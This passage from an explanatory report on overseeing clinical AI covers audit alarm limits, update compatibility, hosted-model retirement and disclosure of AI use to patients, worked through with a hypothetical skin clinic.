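The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's smaller fall could be due to chance. The centres with the highest starting rates fell the most, which would happen to some extent if their rates had been high that autumn just by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

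A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before they had the AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after the researchers removed it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

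The two studies can both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the AI. A hospital that intends to keep its AI couldn't count on that recovery, because its doctors would work unaided only on occasional days when the system is down, much like the Polish doctors.

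*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one, which is too little to treat the loss as established. The skin clinic can still watch for it with almost no extra work, because its software already locks each dermatologist's first judgment before showing the AI's output.

### Telling the causes apart

The clinic can usually narrow down the cause by looking at the first judgments and the AI's verdicts separately.

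| What the clinic sees | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments and the AI both get worse | Different cases | Patients' ages, who referred them, how many had melanoma |
| The AI gets worse and first judgments do not | The data feed | Dates of changes to cameras, phones and software |
| First judgments get worse and the AI does not | The users | Workload, staff turnover, minutes spent on each photograph |
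| Neither gets worse, but final decisions do | The users | How often staff correct the AI, and how often they wrongly give way to it |

The table is only a guide. Blurred photographs from a new phone could make both the dermatologists and the AI less accurate, which would look like a change in cases. The clinic can also keep a few hundred old photographs and run them through the AI from time to time. If the verdicts differ from last time, something in the software has changed, whether or not the vendor announced it. If they are the same, the camera could still be the problem, because it didn't take the old photographs.

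### How large a rise would the clinic notice?

Suppose the clinic audits 400 randomly chosen decisions every quarter. If its true error rate stays at 8.5%, it will find 34 errors on average, but some quarters will have more and others fewer. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

√(0.085 × 0.915 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.014

A common quality-control rule is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors above the usual rate. Here the limit is 0.085 + 3 × 0.014 ≈ 0.127, or 12.7%, so the clinic would investigate if it found 51 errors or more.

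This alarm would go off by chance about once a century. But if the true error rate rose to 10.5%, the quarterly sample would contain 42 errors on average, and the probability of reaching the 51 needed to trigger the alarm would be only about 9%. The clinic would take nearly three years, on average, to notice the change. At 40 photographs a day, it makes about 2,500 decisions a quarter, so it would make nearly 600 extra errors in that time.

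The limit in the clinic could be two standard errors, or 11.3%, which means 46 errors or more. A factory may have good reason to use three standard errors if a false alarm stops the production line, but in the clinic a false alarm takes somebody a few days of looking through files.

Another option is a running total, known as a CUSUM chart. Each quarter, the clinic adds the number of errors and subtracts 38, which is halfway between the usual 34 and the 42 it wants to detect. The clinic resets the total to zero if it goes negative and investigates if it reaches 19. With 41, 45, 39, 44 and 45 errors in successive quarters, the total would be 3, 10, 11, 17 and then 24, so the clinic would investigate in the fifth quarter even though no single quarter looked alarming.

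| Rule | False alarms | Average wait after a rise to 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 51 errors in a quarter | About one in 100 years | Nearly 3 years |
| 46 errors in a quarter | About one in 11 years | 11 months |
| Running total of 19 | About one in 100 years | 16 months |

The running total is clearly better than the 51-error limit because it has about as few false alarms and a much shorter wait. The choice between the running total and the 46-error limit is closer, but the 46-error limit is probably better in a clinic where somebody has to explain the rule to colleagues.

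All three rules assume that 8.5% is the right starting point. The clinic estimated it from 1,000 photographs, so the true rate could easily have been between about 7% and 10%. The clinic should recalculate the limit after a year of audits, unless something has gone wrong by then.

Clinics can also pool their audits. If ten similar clinics each contributed 400 cases, the three-standard-error limit for the group would be 9.8%, and a rise to 10.5% at every clinic would trigger the alarm in the first quarter about nine times out of ten. If only one clinic's rate rose to 10.5%, the group's rate would rise from 8.5% to 8.7%, too small a change to notice. Pooling therefore helps detect faults in a shared AI, but it is poor at detecting problems at a single clinic, such as tired staff.

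### A monitoring commitment

Audits are imprecise, and they are also slow because reference outcomes arrive late. The clinic can supplement them by checking each week what share of photographs the AI calls malignant, which requires no outcomes. If the usual share is 20% and the clinic has 200 photographs a week, limits set three standard errors either side would be 11.5% and 28.5%. A tripling like the one in Scotland would be obvious within a day or two. However, the share could stay at 20% while the AI picked out the wrong photographs, so the clinic would still need the audit.

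Its entry in the record could look like this.

| | Weekly check | Quarterly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of photographs that the AI calls malignant | Wrong final decisions, with errors in first judgments and AI verdicts counted separately |
| Sample | All photographs, about 200 | 400 decisions chosen at random, including patients sent home |
| Interval | Every Monday | Every quarter, once outcomes for the sample are in |
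| Alarm limit | Below 11.5% or above 28.5% | 46 wrong final decisions or more |
| Person responsible | The clinic's imaging manager | A named senior dermatologist |
| Action on alarm | Rerun the stored photographs and check for equipment changes the same day; work without the AI until somebody has explained the change | Review the wrong decisions within two weeks; until then, send every disagreement to a second dermatologist |
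| Incident reports | Staff tell the imaging manager the same day, who tells the vendor | The senior dermatologist reviews all reports and informs the regulator where the law requires it |

A monitoring plan needs to define its performance measure exactly. At Emory, 25% of the visits that the sepsis model flagged involved sepsis, but only 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis onset. Both figures are correct, so if a hospital switched from reporting the first to reporting the second, the model's performance would appear to have dropped sharply.

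The measure should also be as independent of the AI as possible. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the data may count a patient without sepsis as a correct prediction. The hospitals' sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance, but a hospital that relied on such data for years could see its model's measured accuracy rise even if its predictions had not improved.

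Someone must be responsible for responding to each alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between overseeing single outputs as they appear and overseeing the system's behaviour over many cases. A dermatologist who corrects the AI on one mole is overseeing a single output. She is in no position to notice a slight rise in its error rate over several months, even if she has been told to "monitor the AI".

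Incident reports can reveal problems that the rates miss. If the software put two patients' verdicts in the wrong files, the quarter's error rate would barely move, but a nurse who noticed could report it in minutes. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, wants staff to report misuse of a system as well as faults in its output. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of US healthcare organisations, recommends deciding on severity levels, a response team and vendor contacts before an incident occurs. It also recommends staged responses, from restricting the AI's output to shutting down the system, with a plan for continuing care at each stage. The number of reports can't replace an error rate, though, because unnoticed errors go unreported.

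### Who will do the work?

Current guidance is clearer about what to monitor than about which results should raise an alarm. Helsedirektoratet recommends tracking input data, patient populations and outputs, comparing predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring more closely when a system works with more autonomy. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also recommends tracking override patterns, reporting monthly or quarterly, reassessing the system yearly and setting thresholds that trigger revalidation. Both leave the sample sizes and alarm limits to the hospital. A hospital could follow either and still end up with the 51-error limit, or with an audit of 50 cases that could detect almost nothing.

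Many hospitals do not seem to check their tools even once. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, three years after its replacement came out. Some may have tested it and been satisfied, since it scored 0.84 at one of the four sites in the 2026 study. But it scored 0.65 at another, so a hospital that has not tested the model cannot know how well it works on its own patients.

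Small deployers can fairly argue that they cannot do all this. If a second dermatologist spent five minutes on each of the 400 audited photographs, the audit would take 33 hours a quarter, not counting patient follow-up. A clinic with five photographs a day sees only about 310 a quarter, so it could not reach 400 even by checking every one. Larger services also have too few cases when they look at subgroups. Kelly and colleagues had 9,266 women at two services over about two months, too few to tell whether the AI treated different groups fairly. They estimate that each group would need 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers small and rural organisations a shorter set of baseline requirements, which is sensible but does not solve the shortage of cases.

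The developer could do some of the monitoring. If the AI runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see the output for every customer and might notice that outputs changed on the same day at all clinics with a certain camera. But it cannot see final decisions or reference outcomes unless the clinics send them, and it has a commercial reason to delay reporting bad news. Kelly and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, call for independent platforms to monitor performance and for central oversight of fairness.

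An outside body could test an AI product once on behalf of every hospital that uses it. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* used an external quality assurance scheme to compare two versions of a commercial AI with a large group of trained human readers on test mammograms. The study did not measure how the AI influences the people who read with it, and the test images in a central scheme would not come from each hospital's own scanner.

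So shared monitoring can cover most of the work on the AI itself, but the deployer still has to watch its own equipment and staff. Even the clinic with five photographs a day can do some of this. At 25 photographs a week, the upper limit for the share the AI labels "malignant" would be 44%, and a jump from 20% to 60% would probably be detected in the first week. The clinic could also keep an incident log and send 50 audited cases a quarter to a pool. It would still have little chance of detecting a gradual decline among its own two or three dermatologists, and it should say so in its record.

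## Which changes require new evidence?

The skin clinic's alarms go off only after something has changed. An update is easier to handle because someone chooses to make it, and the clinic can usually test it before it affects patients. But testing every security patch with dermatologists would leave them little time for patients, so the clinic needs a rule for which changes to test and how thoroughly.

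Better accuracy alone is not enough reason to accept an update, because people learn where an AI fails and adjust how closely they check it. If the clinic's AI often misjudges moles under thick hair, its dermatologists will check those carefully and the rest less so. A new version might handle hair well but misjudge lesions on the nose, where the dermatologists have learned to trust it. More errors could then reach patients even though the AI makes fewer.

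### An experiment with boxes

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game. Players judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Players who accepted the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while those who declined it neither gained nor lost. Always accepting earned nothing on average, so players could profit only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

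Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin's errors were now limited to small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and their results improved. For others, Marvin started to make mistakes on objects it used to get right, and these players did worse than people who had kept the 80% version.

The game's design rather favoured this result. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the better AI could add little to a player's earnings, while misplaced trust could lose them a lot. Players also couldn't judge the boxes themselves, whereas a dermatologist can look at the mole. The experiment shows that a better AI can make a team perform worse, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

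Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. In pairs of models trained to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, the later model had 25 times as much training data and performed better overall, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Few product updates involve such a large increase in data, so most are probably less disruptive.

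### The skin clinic's update

Suppose an update cuts the AI's errors from 100 to 80 in 1,000 photographs. It fixes 60 of the old errors, leaves 40 and introduces 40 new ones. The dermatologists still catch 35% of the old errors, but none of the new ones.

| | AI errors | Caught by staff | Missed by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| New version, old errors | 40 | 14 | 26 |
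| New version, new errors | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Staff also add 20 errors of their own with either version, so the team's total rises from 65 + 20 = 85 to 26 + 40 + 20 = 86, even though the AI makes 20 fewer errors.

The old version was right on 900 photographs and the new one is still right on 860 of them, so compatibility is 860 ÷ 900 = 0.96. Although 0.96 is close to 1, it is only halfway between the worst and best scores the clinic could have got. If all 80 of the new version's errors had been on photographs the old version got right, compatibility would still have been 820 ÷ 900 = 0.91.

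The assumption that staff catch no new errors is pessimistic. If they caught two of the 40, the team would make 84 errors and the update would be a slight improvement. If they caught 35%, as with the old errors, the total would be 72. The clinic's protocol should help staff catch them, because a dermatologist who has already recorded "malignant" has a reason to question a wrong "benign" from the AI. The assumption would be more plausible in a clinic that showed the AI's verdict first.

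The compatibility score also leaves out the errors that the update fixes, and some fixes are worth more than others. Staff were already catching 21 of the 60 fixed errors, so patients benefit only from fixing the other 39, which staff used to miss. The update also introduces 40 new errors that staff may miss. If the 60 fixed errors had included all 35 that staff used to catch, the benefit would have been only 25 and the team's total would have risen to 100.

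### Later tests of updates

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with the help of face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and the software switched at random between a model from 2017 and a better one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed. They were right 49% of the time, and reported a change slightly more often when there had been none (62%) than when there had been one (57%).

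The new model found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one, while participants' own success rate rose only from 56% to 63%. Mohanty and colleagues call this improvement minimal, but they counted only matches that the software had already shown the participant. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the person and the software together found about 30% of all matches with the old model and 48% with the new one, which is a large improvement. The study is good evidence that people overlook updates, but participants had no time to get used to the old model before it changed, so it is weak evidence about whether updates upset habits.

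For medical risk scores, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, point out that the original compatibility score depends on the threshold. In one of their examples, the old and new models both rank every patient correctly, yet the score can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on where the developer sets the new model's threshold. Their alternative uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. Among the pairs the old model ranked correctly, it measures how many the new model also ranks correctly.

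They then trained models to predict hospital deaths, with a penalty for breaking correct rankings. Their measure rose from 0.947 to 0.966, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. A vendor could therefore reduce disruption without giving up much accuracy, and the skin clinic could reasonably ask for this. But Ötles and colleagues did not test whether clinicians decide better with the more compatible model, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what counts as a good score.

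It is well established that updates introduce new errors, but there is still little evidence that these errors make experienced professionals' decisions worse. This is enough to justify counting new errors, which takes little effort, but not rejecting every update that introduces some.

### Changes that regulators accept in advance

In the US, a developer often needs the FDA's permission again before it makes a significant change to an authorised medical device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers a way to avoid repeated applications. The developer includes a plan for future changes in its marketing submission. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the developer can make the planned changes without applying again each time. The plan has three parts, which the skin clinic's vendor could fill in like this:

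- **Description of modifications.** The vendor will retrain the AI once a year on new photographs from the same types of camera.
- **Modification protocol.** It will test each version on 5,000 photographs that it has not used for training, and release the version only if it misses no more melanomas than the last one.
- **Impact assessment.** Retraining could make the AI less accurate for patients with darker skin, so the vendor will test that group separately.

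This outline would allow the vendor to add a limit on new errors, and a clinic with some bargaining power could ask for one.

The FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans on 4 December 2024, replacing a draft from April 2023, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version dates from August 2025. It also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). There seems to be little public evidence on how developers use these plans or whether devices with plans get better updates.

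The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. It requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer who makes such a modification takes on the developer's duties. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the technical file.

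Both approaches benefit developers who plan changes in advance, but they differ mainly in how they treat unplanned changes. Under the EU definition, an unplanned change needs no new assessment if the system still complies and its purpose stays the same. The clinic's update would probably need none, because the AI's purpose is unchanged and its accuracy has improved. The 40 new errors would matter only if they pushed some other measure, such as accuracy for a particular group, below what the Act requires.

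Neither approach properly covers the interaction protocol. If a vendor redesigned its screen to show the verdict before the dermatologist's own judgment, the product would change and the rules could apply. If the software already offers both orders and the clinic switches between them, the device stays the same and the vendor may never find out. A clinic that stopped requiring a second dermatologist to confirm overrides would also leave the AI unchanged, yet one such rule determined whether recalls rose or fell in the Scottish breast-screening study. The deployer therefore has to record such changes itself.

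### When the model belongs to someone else

Many newer products send each case to a large language model that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own servers. The provider can change or withdraw the model, and the deployer cannot keep a copy. A vendor that relies on such a model can't promise a hospital more notice of these changes than the provider gives the vendor.

The usual protection is version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of the newest one. The version stays fixed until the provider retires it, after which every request fails. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the usual lifetime of a hosted version at 12 to 18 months and warns that providers do not always publish a list of changes when they update a model.

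AI providers give different amounts of notice before retiring a model. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for its main models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

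Sixty days is short for a clinic. At 200 photographs a week, the skin clinic would see about 1,700 in that time, fewer than the about 1,900 it needs to compare its team with the AI. Many reference outcomes would also arrive after the shutdown. The clinic would therefore have to rely on stored photographs.

Many software projects don't switch models before the old one is shut down. Kim examined code changes in public projects on GitHub and estimates that 82% of switches away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, which checks that a new version still gets right what the old one got right. These figures may make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the late switches showed no sign that anything had broken, and some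 of the projects were probably not in use. A hospital with a support contract should also do better than a hobbyist.

Longer notice seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that switches happen on time. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one service, about 13% of switches were late, compared with 79% to 98% for Anthropic models with two to four months' notice. With six months' notice for an OpenAI preview model, 97% were still late.

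Some programs failed without showing an error, including one for identifying dog breeds that returned "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared. A skin program that failed in the same way might return "benign" every time, so the clinic has good reason to keep its weekly check on the share of photographs classified as malignant.

Regression tests also matter for language models, which can fail problems they used to solve even when an update raises their average accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls such a failure a "negative flip". The negative flip rate is 1 minus the compatibility score, so the skin clinic's rate is 40 ÷ 900, or 4.4%. In the paper, five updates of small open-weight models all raised average accuracy. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved between 121 and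 296 problems, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the problems the old one had solved.

*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% on some tasks, and more flips when the overall improvement was small. The clinic should therefore run the test even when a vendor calls an update minor. Both studies used models that researchers can run themselves, so the rates for today's hosted models could be quite different.

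The AI's own confidence does not reliably show which answers an update has broken. On one multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu found that the new model's confidence identified broken answers fairly well, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the score was 0.59 to 0.63. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three examples they highlight, and it is impossible once a provider has withdrawn the old model. The clinic needs to run stored cases with known outcomes through both versions while both still exist.

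*AI Assurance* advises retesting every step of a product that calls a language model several times for each case, for instance to sort the question, search the records and then write the answer. Testing the final answer alone could miss a fault that affects only unusual cases.

### Three levels of testing

Ferrario and colleagues leave the deployer to decide which changes should trigger a new evaluation. The skin clinic can decide based on what each change could affect. If a change can't alter the AI's output or anything that staff see or do, it can't alter the team's errors, and a log entry is enough. If it can alter the output, the clinic should count the AI's errors again. If it alters how people use the output, or if the new errors could outweigh the useful fixes, the clinic needs to test its staff with the AI.

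| | Log only | Retest the AI | Retest joint performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Security patches, faster servers | New model, version or threshold; new cameras | New interface, protocol, purpose or patient group; any update that fails the AI retest |
| Test | Rerun stored photographs and confirm that the verdicts are the same | Run 1,000 stored photographs through both versions; count fixed and new errors, including by skin tone | Four dermatologists assess 200 stored photographs under the real protocol |
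| Pass | No verdict changes | No more missed melanomas, and clearly fewer new errors than fixed errors that staff used to miss | No sign that the team will make more errors than before |
| Who approves | Imaging manager | Senior dermatologist | Medical director |
| What users hear | An entry in the change log | A notice before launch, with examples of fixed and new errors | The same, plus a short training session |
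| How to roll back | Reinstall the previous software | Keep the old version ready for three months | Restore the old version and the old protocol together |

New cameras can change the AI's output as much as an update to the AI itself, so they belong in the middle column.

The clinic's update would fail the AI retest because its 40 new errors outnumber the 39 useful fixes, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Even the fall from 100 errors to 80 is only borderline evidence that the updated AI is better, since McNemar's test on 60 fixed and 40 new errors gives a *p*-value of about 0.05. The rule therefore requires "clearly fewer" new errors, and requires the joint retest when results are close.

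For that test, the clinic would include all 40 photographs with new errors among the 200. If the dermatologists caught 14 of these errors, their true catch rate would probably be between about 20% and 50%. If they caught none, it would probably be below 10%. The clinic could easily tell these results apart, although it could never directly detect the difference between 85 and 86 errors. The test would probably overstate the catch rate slightly, because dermatologists tend to become suspicious of an AI that is wrong this often. The next quarterly audit would check the result.

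The vendor must not have used the stored photographs for training, and the clinic should replace some of them each year as cameras and patients change. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so the clinic should run the same version twice to see how much the verdicts vary without any update.

The notice to users should describe the change. *What Lies Beneath?* also followed ten regular users who knew only that a new face-recognition model was available. They formed conflicting theories of how it worked, and some thought it was faster, though both models took the same time. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and even a bare notice of an update helped to repair trust after failures. Nobody seems to have tested whether examples of new errors help professionals catch them,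 but showing dermatologists ten photographs takes only a few minutes. Bansal and colleagues warn that some changes are too complicated to summarise and that frequent retraining would tire people, which is a reason to combine small updates into fewer large ones.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that contracts require advance notice of changes, and that hospitals validate updates in a separate test environment and have a procedure for restoring the old model. Rolling back quickly matters because it is also an update for anyone who has got used to the new version. The skin clinic's new AI is right on 920 photographs and the old one is right on 860 of those, so the compatibility of going back is 860 ÷ 920 = 0.93, slightly worse than for the original update. If a hosted model has been retired, the clinic can't go back to it, so the plan has to name another model that the clinic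 has already tested or explain how staff will work without AI.

### Is it worth the wait?

The AI retest needs a computer and perhaps an hour of somebody's time, so the clinic should always do it before launch.

The joint retest takes more of the dermatologists' time, about 22 hours for 200 photographs at 6.5 minutes each. Waiting for the results can also harm patients. If the staff would catch 35% of the new errors, the update would cut the team's errors from 85 to 72 per 1,000, and each week of delay would lead to two or three avoidable errors. If they would catch none, a week's delay would prevent only 0.2 errors.

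On these figures, a long delay is hard to defend, but the test can still be worthwhile because the clinic can act on the result. If the test shows that staff miss all the new errors, and training raises their catch rate to 35%, the team makes 14 fewer errors per 1,000 photographs, or about 140 a year. At the stricter of the two values of λ used earlier, avoiding 16 errors is worth 22 hours, so the test is worthwhile if it has at least a one in nine chance of leading to such an improvement. The case for testing is weaker if training doesn't work well or if the vendor replaces the version again after three months.

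A sensible compromise is to allow two weeks for the joint retest of a new version that makes fewer errors overall and misses no more melanomas than the current one. If the clinic has not finished by then, it can launch the update anyway and send every disagreement to a second dermatologist until it has the results. Changes to the protocol can usually wait longer, because the clinic chooses when to make them and no provider is about to switch off the old protocol.

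A clinic with five photographs a day would need 40 weeks to collect 1,000 for its test set. It could instead share a set with similar clinics and add a few dozen photographs from its own cameras. It probably couldn't spare 22 hours for a joint retest, so getting a second opinion on disagreements for the first month would be a better use of its time.

Urgent repairs should be exempt from testing before installation. If the vendor discovers that the current version sometimes attaches a result to the wrong patient, the clinic should install the correction or switch the AI off that day, and run the tests afterwards.

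## Who needs which part of the record?

After a year of use, the skin clinic's record might contain a protocol form, four facts on each of about 10,000 photographs, the results of four audits and a log of every update. A patient worried about a mole needs perhaps five lines of this, while an inspector investigating a missed melanoma may need nearly all of it.

### Affected persons

An affected person has to decide whether to accept the decision, seek a second opinion or contest it. The clinic's overall error rate of 8.5% is of limited help here because errors are much more common when the dermatologist and the AI disagree. About 5% of final decisions are wrong when the dermatologist's first judgment matches the AI's verdict (40 of 860), compared with about 32% when it doesn't (45 of 140). Learning only that the clinic uses AI therefore doesn't help a patient much, but learning that her dermatologist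 and the AI disagreed gives her good reason to ask for another opinion.

For a dermatology patient, the most useful page would state whether the AI assessed her photograph, whether a dermatologist judged it independently, whether the two agreed, how often such decisions are wrong, and whom to call. If a scoring system marked a man's benefits claim as doubtful, he would also need to know which facts about him the system used, because one of them may be wrong.

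Most people want at least to know that AI was involved. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% of whom called it extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them when AI is used. The share who wanted to know about a particular use ranged from 81% for diagnoses and scans to 56% for scheduling appointments. Only 16% believed that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. Saying yes in a survey takes little effort, so these answers don't show that patients would read more than a few lines of a record.

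### Front-line users

A dermatologist who uses AI to assess photographs needs to know what to do with its output. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared most about how to use the output and act on it within their existing work, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance metrics. Clinicians' needs also varied with their role and setting.

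Sixteen interviews in one country cannot show how common these preferences are. But the findings fit ONC's complaint that clinicians rarely opened model cards. They also suggest a reason: the people who write the cards are usually closer to the AI experts than to the clinicians.

The clinicians also reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. A page for users should therefore cover what to do when the AI seems to be wrong. The skin clinic's version could fit on one sheet listing the kinds of lesion the AI judges badly, when staff should disregard it, what to do after a disagreement, who to call, and examples of what the last update changed.

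Performance figures belong on that sheet if they help somebody act. The team's overall gain over the AI does little to help a dermatologist assess the next photograph. The split between the 5% and 32% error rates is more useful, because a dermatologist who knows that about a third of disagreements end in a wrong decision has a reason to ask a colleague, even if she feels confident.

### Managers and purchasing committees

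Managers decide whether to buy a system and later whether to keep it, change how staff use it or drop it. According to AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, hospital leaders may be unsure which tools suit their institution, how to evaluate product claims, how to govern the tools over time and how to prepare staff. Before the purchase, managers need the developer's product document, results from outside tests, and the contract terms on logs and updates. Afterwards, they need their own three error counts, the number of errors staff corrected and the number they added, the interaction cost, and any alarms from monitoring.

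A manager may also want error counts for each dermatologist, which could show who needs training but are easy to misread. If four equally good dermatologists each assess 250 photographs, one could easily make 16 errors and another 26 by chance. Staff who expect to be blamed for a wrong override may also stop overriding the AI. It would be better to give these counts only to the senior dermatologist who runs the training.

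### Regulators, auditors and the public

A regulator decides whether to approve, investigate or restrict a system, and an auditor decides whether the record is accurate. Both need material they can check, including the case log, the model versions, the incident reports and the method for choosing audited cases. If the clinic reports 85 errors, an auditor should be able to pull 50 files at random and check whether the clinic counted the errors in them correctly. A regulator also needs clinics to use the same measures.

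There is little published evidence on which parts of a record are used by managers and regulators. Their needs are easier to infer from the decisions they make than from what they have told researchers.

Members of the public may want to judge whether an institution should use the system, and some will be choosing between clinics. They need to know the system's purpose, an outline of the protocol, the main error counts and who is responsible. Public-sector registers provide some of this for government systems, and a private clinic could publish the same information on a web page. Few patients would read the page, but a journalist or a patients' group might.

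### Should clinics tell patients about the AI?

The main argument for telling patients about AI is that they cannot properly consent to something they don't know about. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US court held that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that AI's part in a diagnosis meets this standard. Courts already care who makes a medical judgment, for example when a hospital substitutes another surgeon, lets a trainee take part or sends a scan elsewhere for reading. The note proposes that clinicians acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in the judgment. Clinicians would not have to explain how the AI works or offer care without it.

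Disclosure also lets people contest a decision. A patient who doesn't know that the AI classified her mole as benign can't ask whether the dermatologist relied on it too much.

One objection to telling patients about AI is that doctors seldom discuss older decision-support tools with them. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), by Michelle Mello and her Stanford colleagues, compares AI with such tools, including automatic electrocardiogram readers. AI is also becoming routine. Healthcare Dive's *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (2026) reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US used predictive AI in 2024, and that 72% of doctors in a 2026 survey used AI in their practice. If every visit comes with five notices about AI, patients will probably stop reading them.

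Notices could also frighten people away from AI that helps them. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). If one patient in ten refused the AI, the skin clinic's errors would rise from 85 per 1,000 photographs to 88 or 89. But some refusals might be sensible, because the clinic's figures suggest that the AI slightly worsens decisions for patients with darker skin.

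Disclosure seems to have a small effect on satisfaction. GIANT Health's *Should health care providers tell patients they are using AI?* describes an experiment in which Duke University researchers showed messages to more than 1,400 people on a patient advisory committee. AI had drafted some of the messages and people had drafted the others, and each message had a label naming AI, a label naming a person or no label. The participants slightly preferred the AI's drafts, but were slightly less satisfied when the label named AI. Disclosure may matter more for a cancer diagnosis than for a message, and people who volunteer for an advisory committee may view their hospital more favourably than other patients do.

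UC San Diego Health had a similar debate about messages that AI drafts for its doctors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that some members of its AI committee thought a notice might worry patients, and pointed out that doctors already use other shortcuts. The committee decided to disclose anyway. Its notice doesn't use the term "AI", but it tells patients that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named doctor reviewed and edited it.

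The case for telling patients about the AI is strongest when it affects their diagnosis or treatment and they can act on the information. In the skin clinic, one sentence with the result would be enough, such as "Your dermatologist and the AI both judged this mole benign." A general notice on the clinic's website could cover most administrative uses. Some would need more, because even a scheduling tool can harm people, as the double-booking in San Francisco showed.

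### Rules in US states

Texas has one of the broadest rules. Since 1 January 2026, healthcare providers there have had to disclose the use of AI in diagnosis or treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. The disclosure must be in plain language and made by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* warns that doctors have to devise their own compliance procedures because the law gives no specific guidance. Reed Smith, a law firm, calls the wording "clunky", so the rule's exact scope will depend partly on how the authorities interpret it.

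The Texas rule would require the skin clinic to disclose that it uses AI, but not whether the dermatologist or the AI assessed the case first, or whether they agreed. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* includes a sample notice assuring patients that the quality of their treatment remains among the practice's "highest priorities", but patients cannot act on that assurance.

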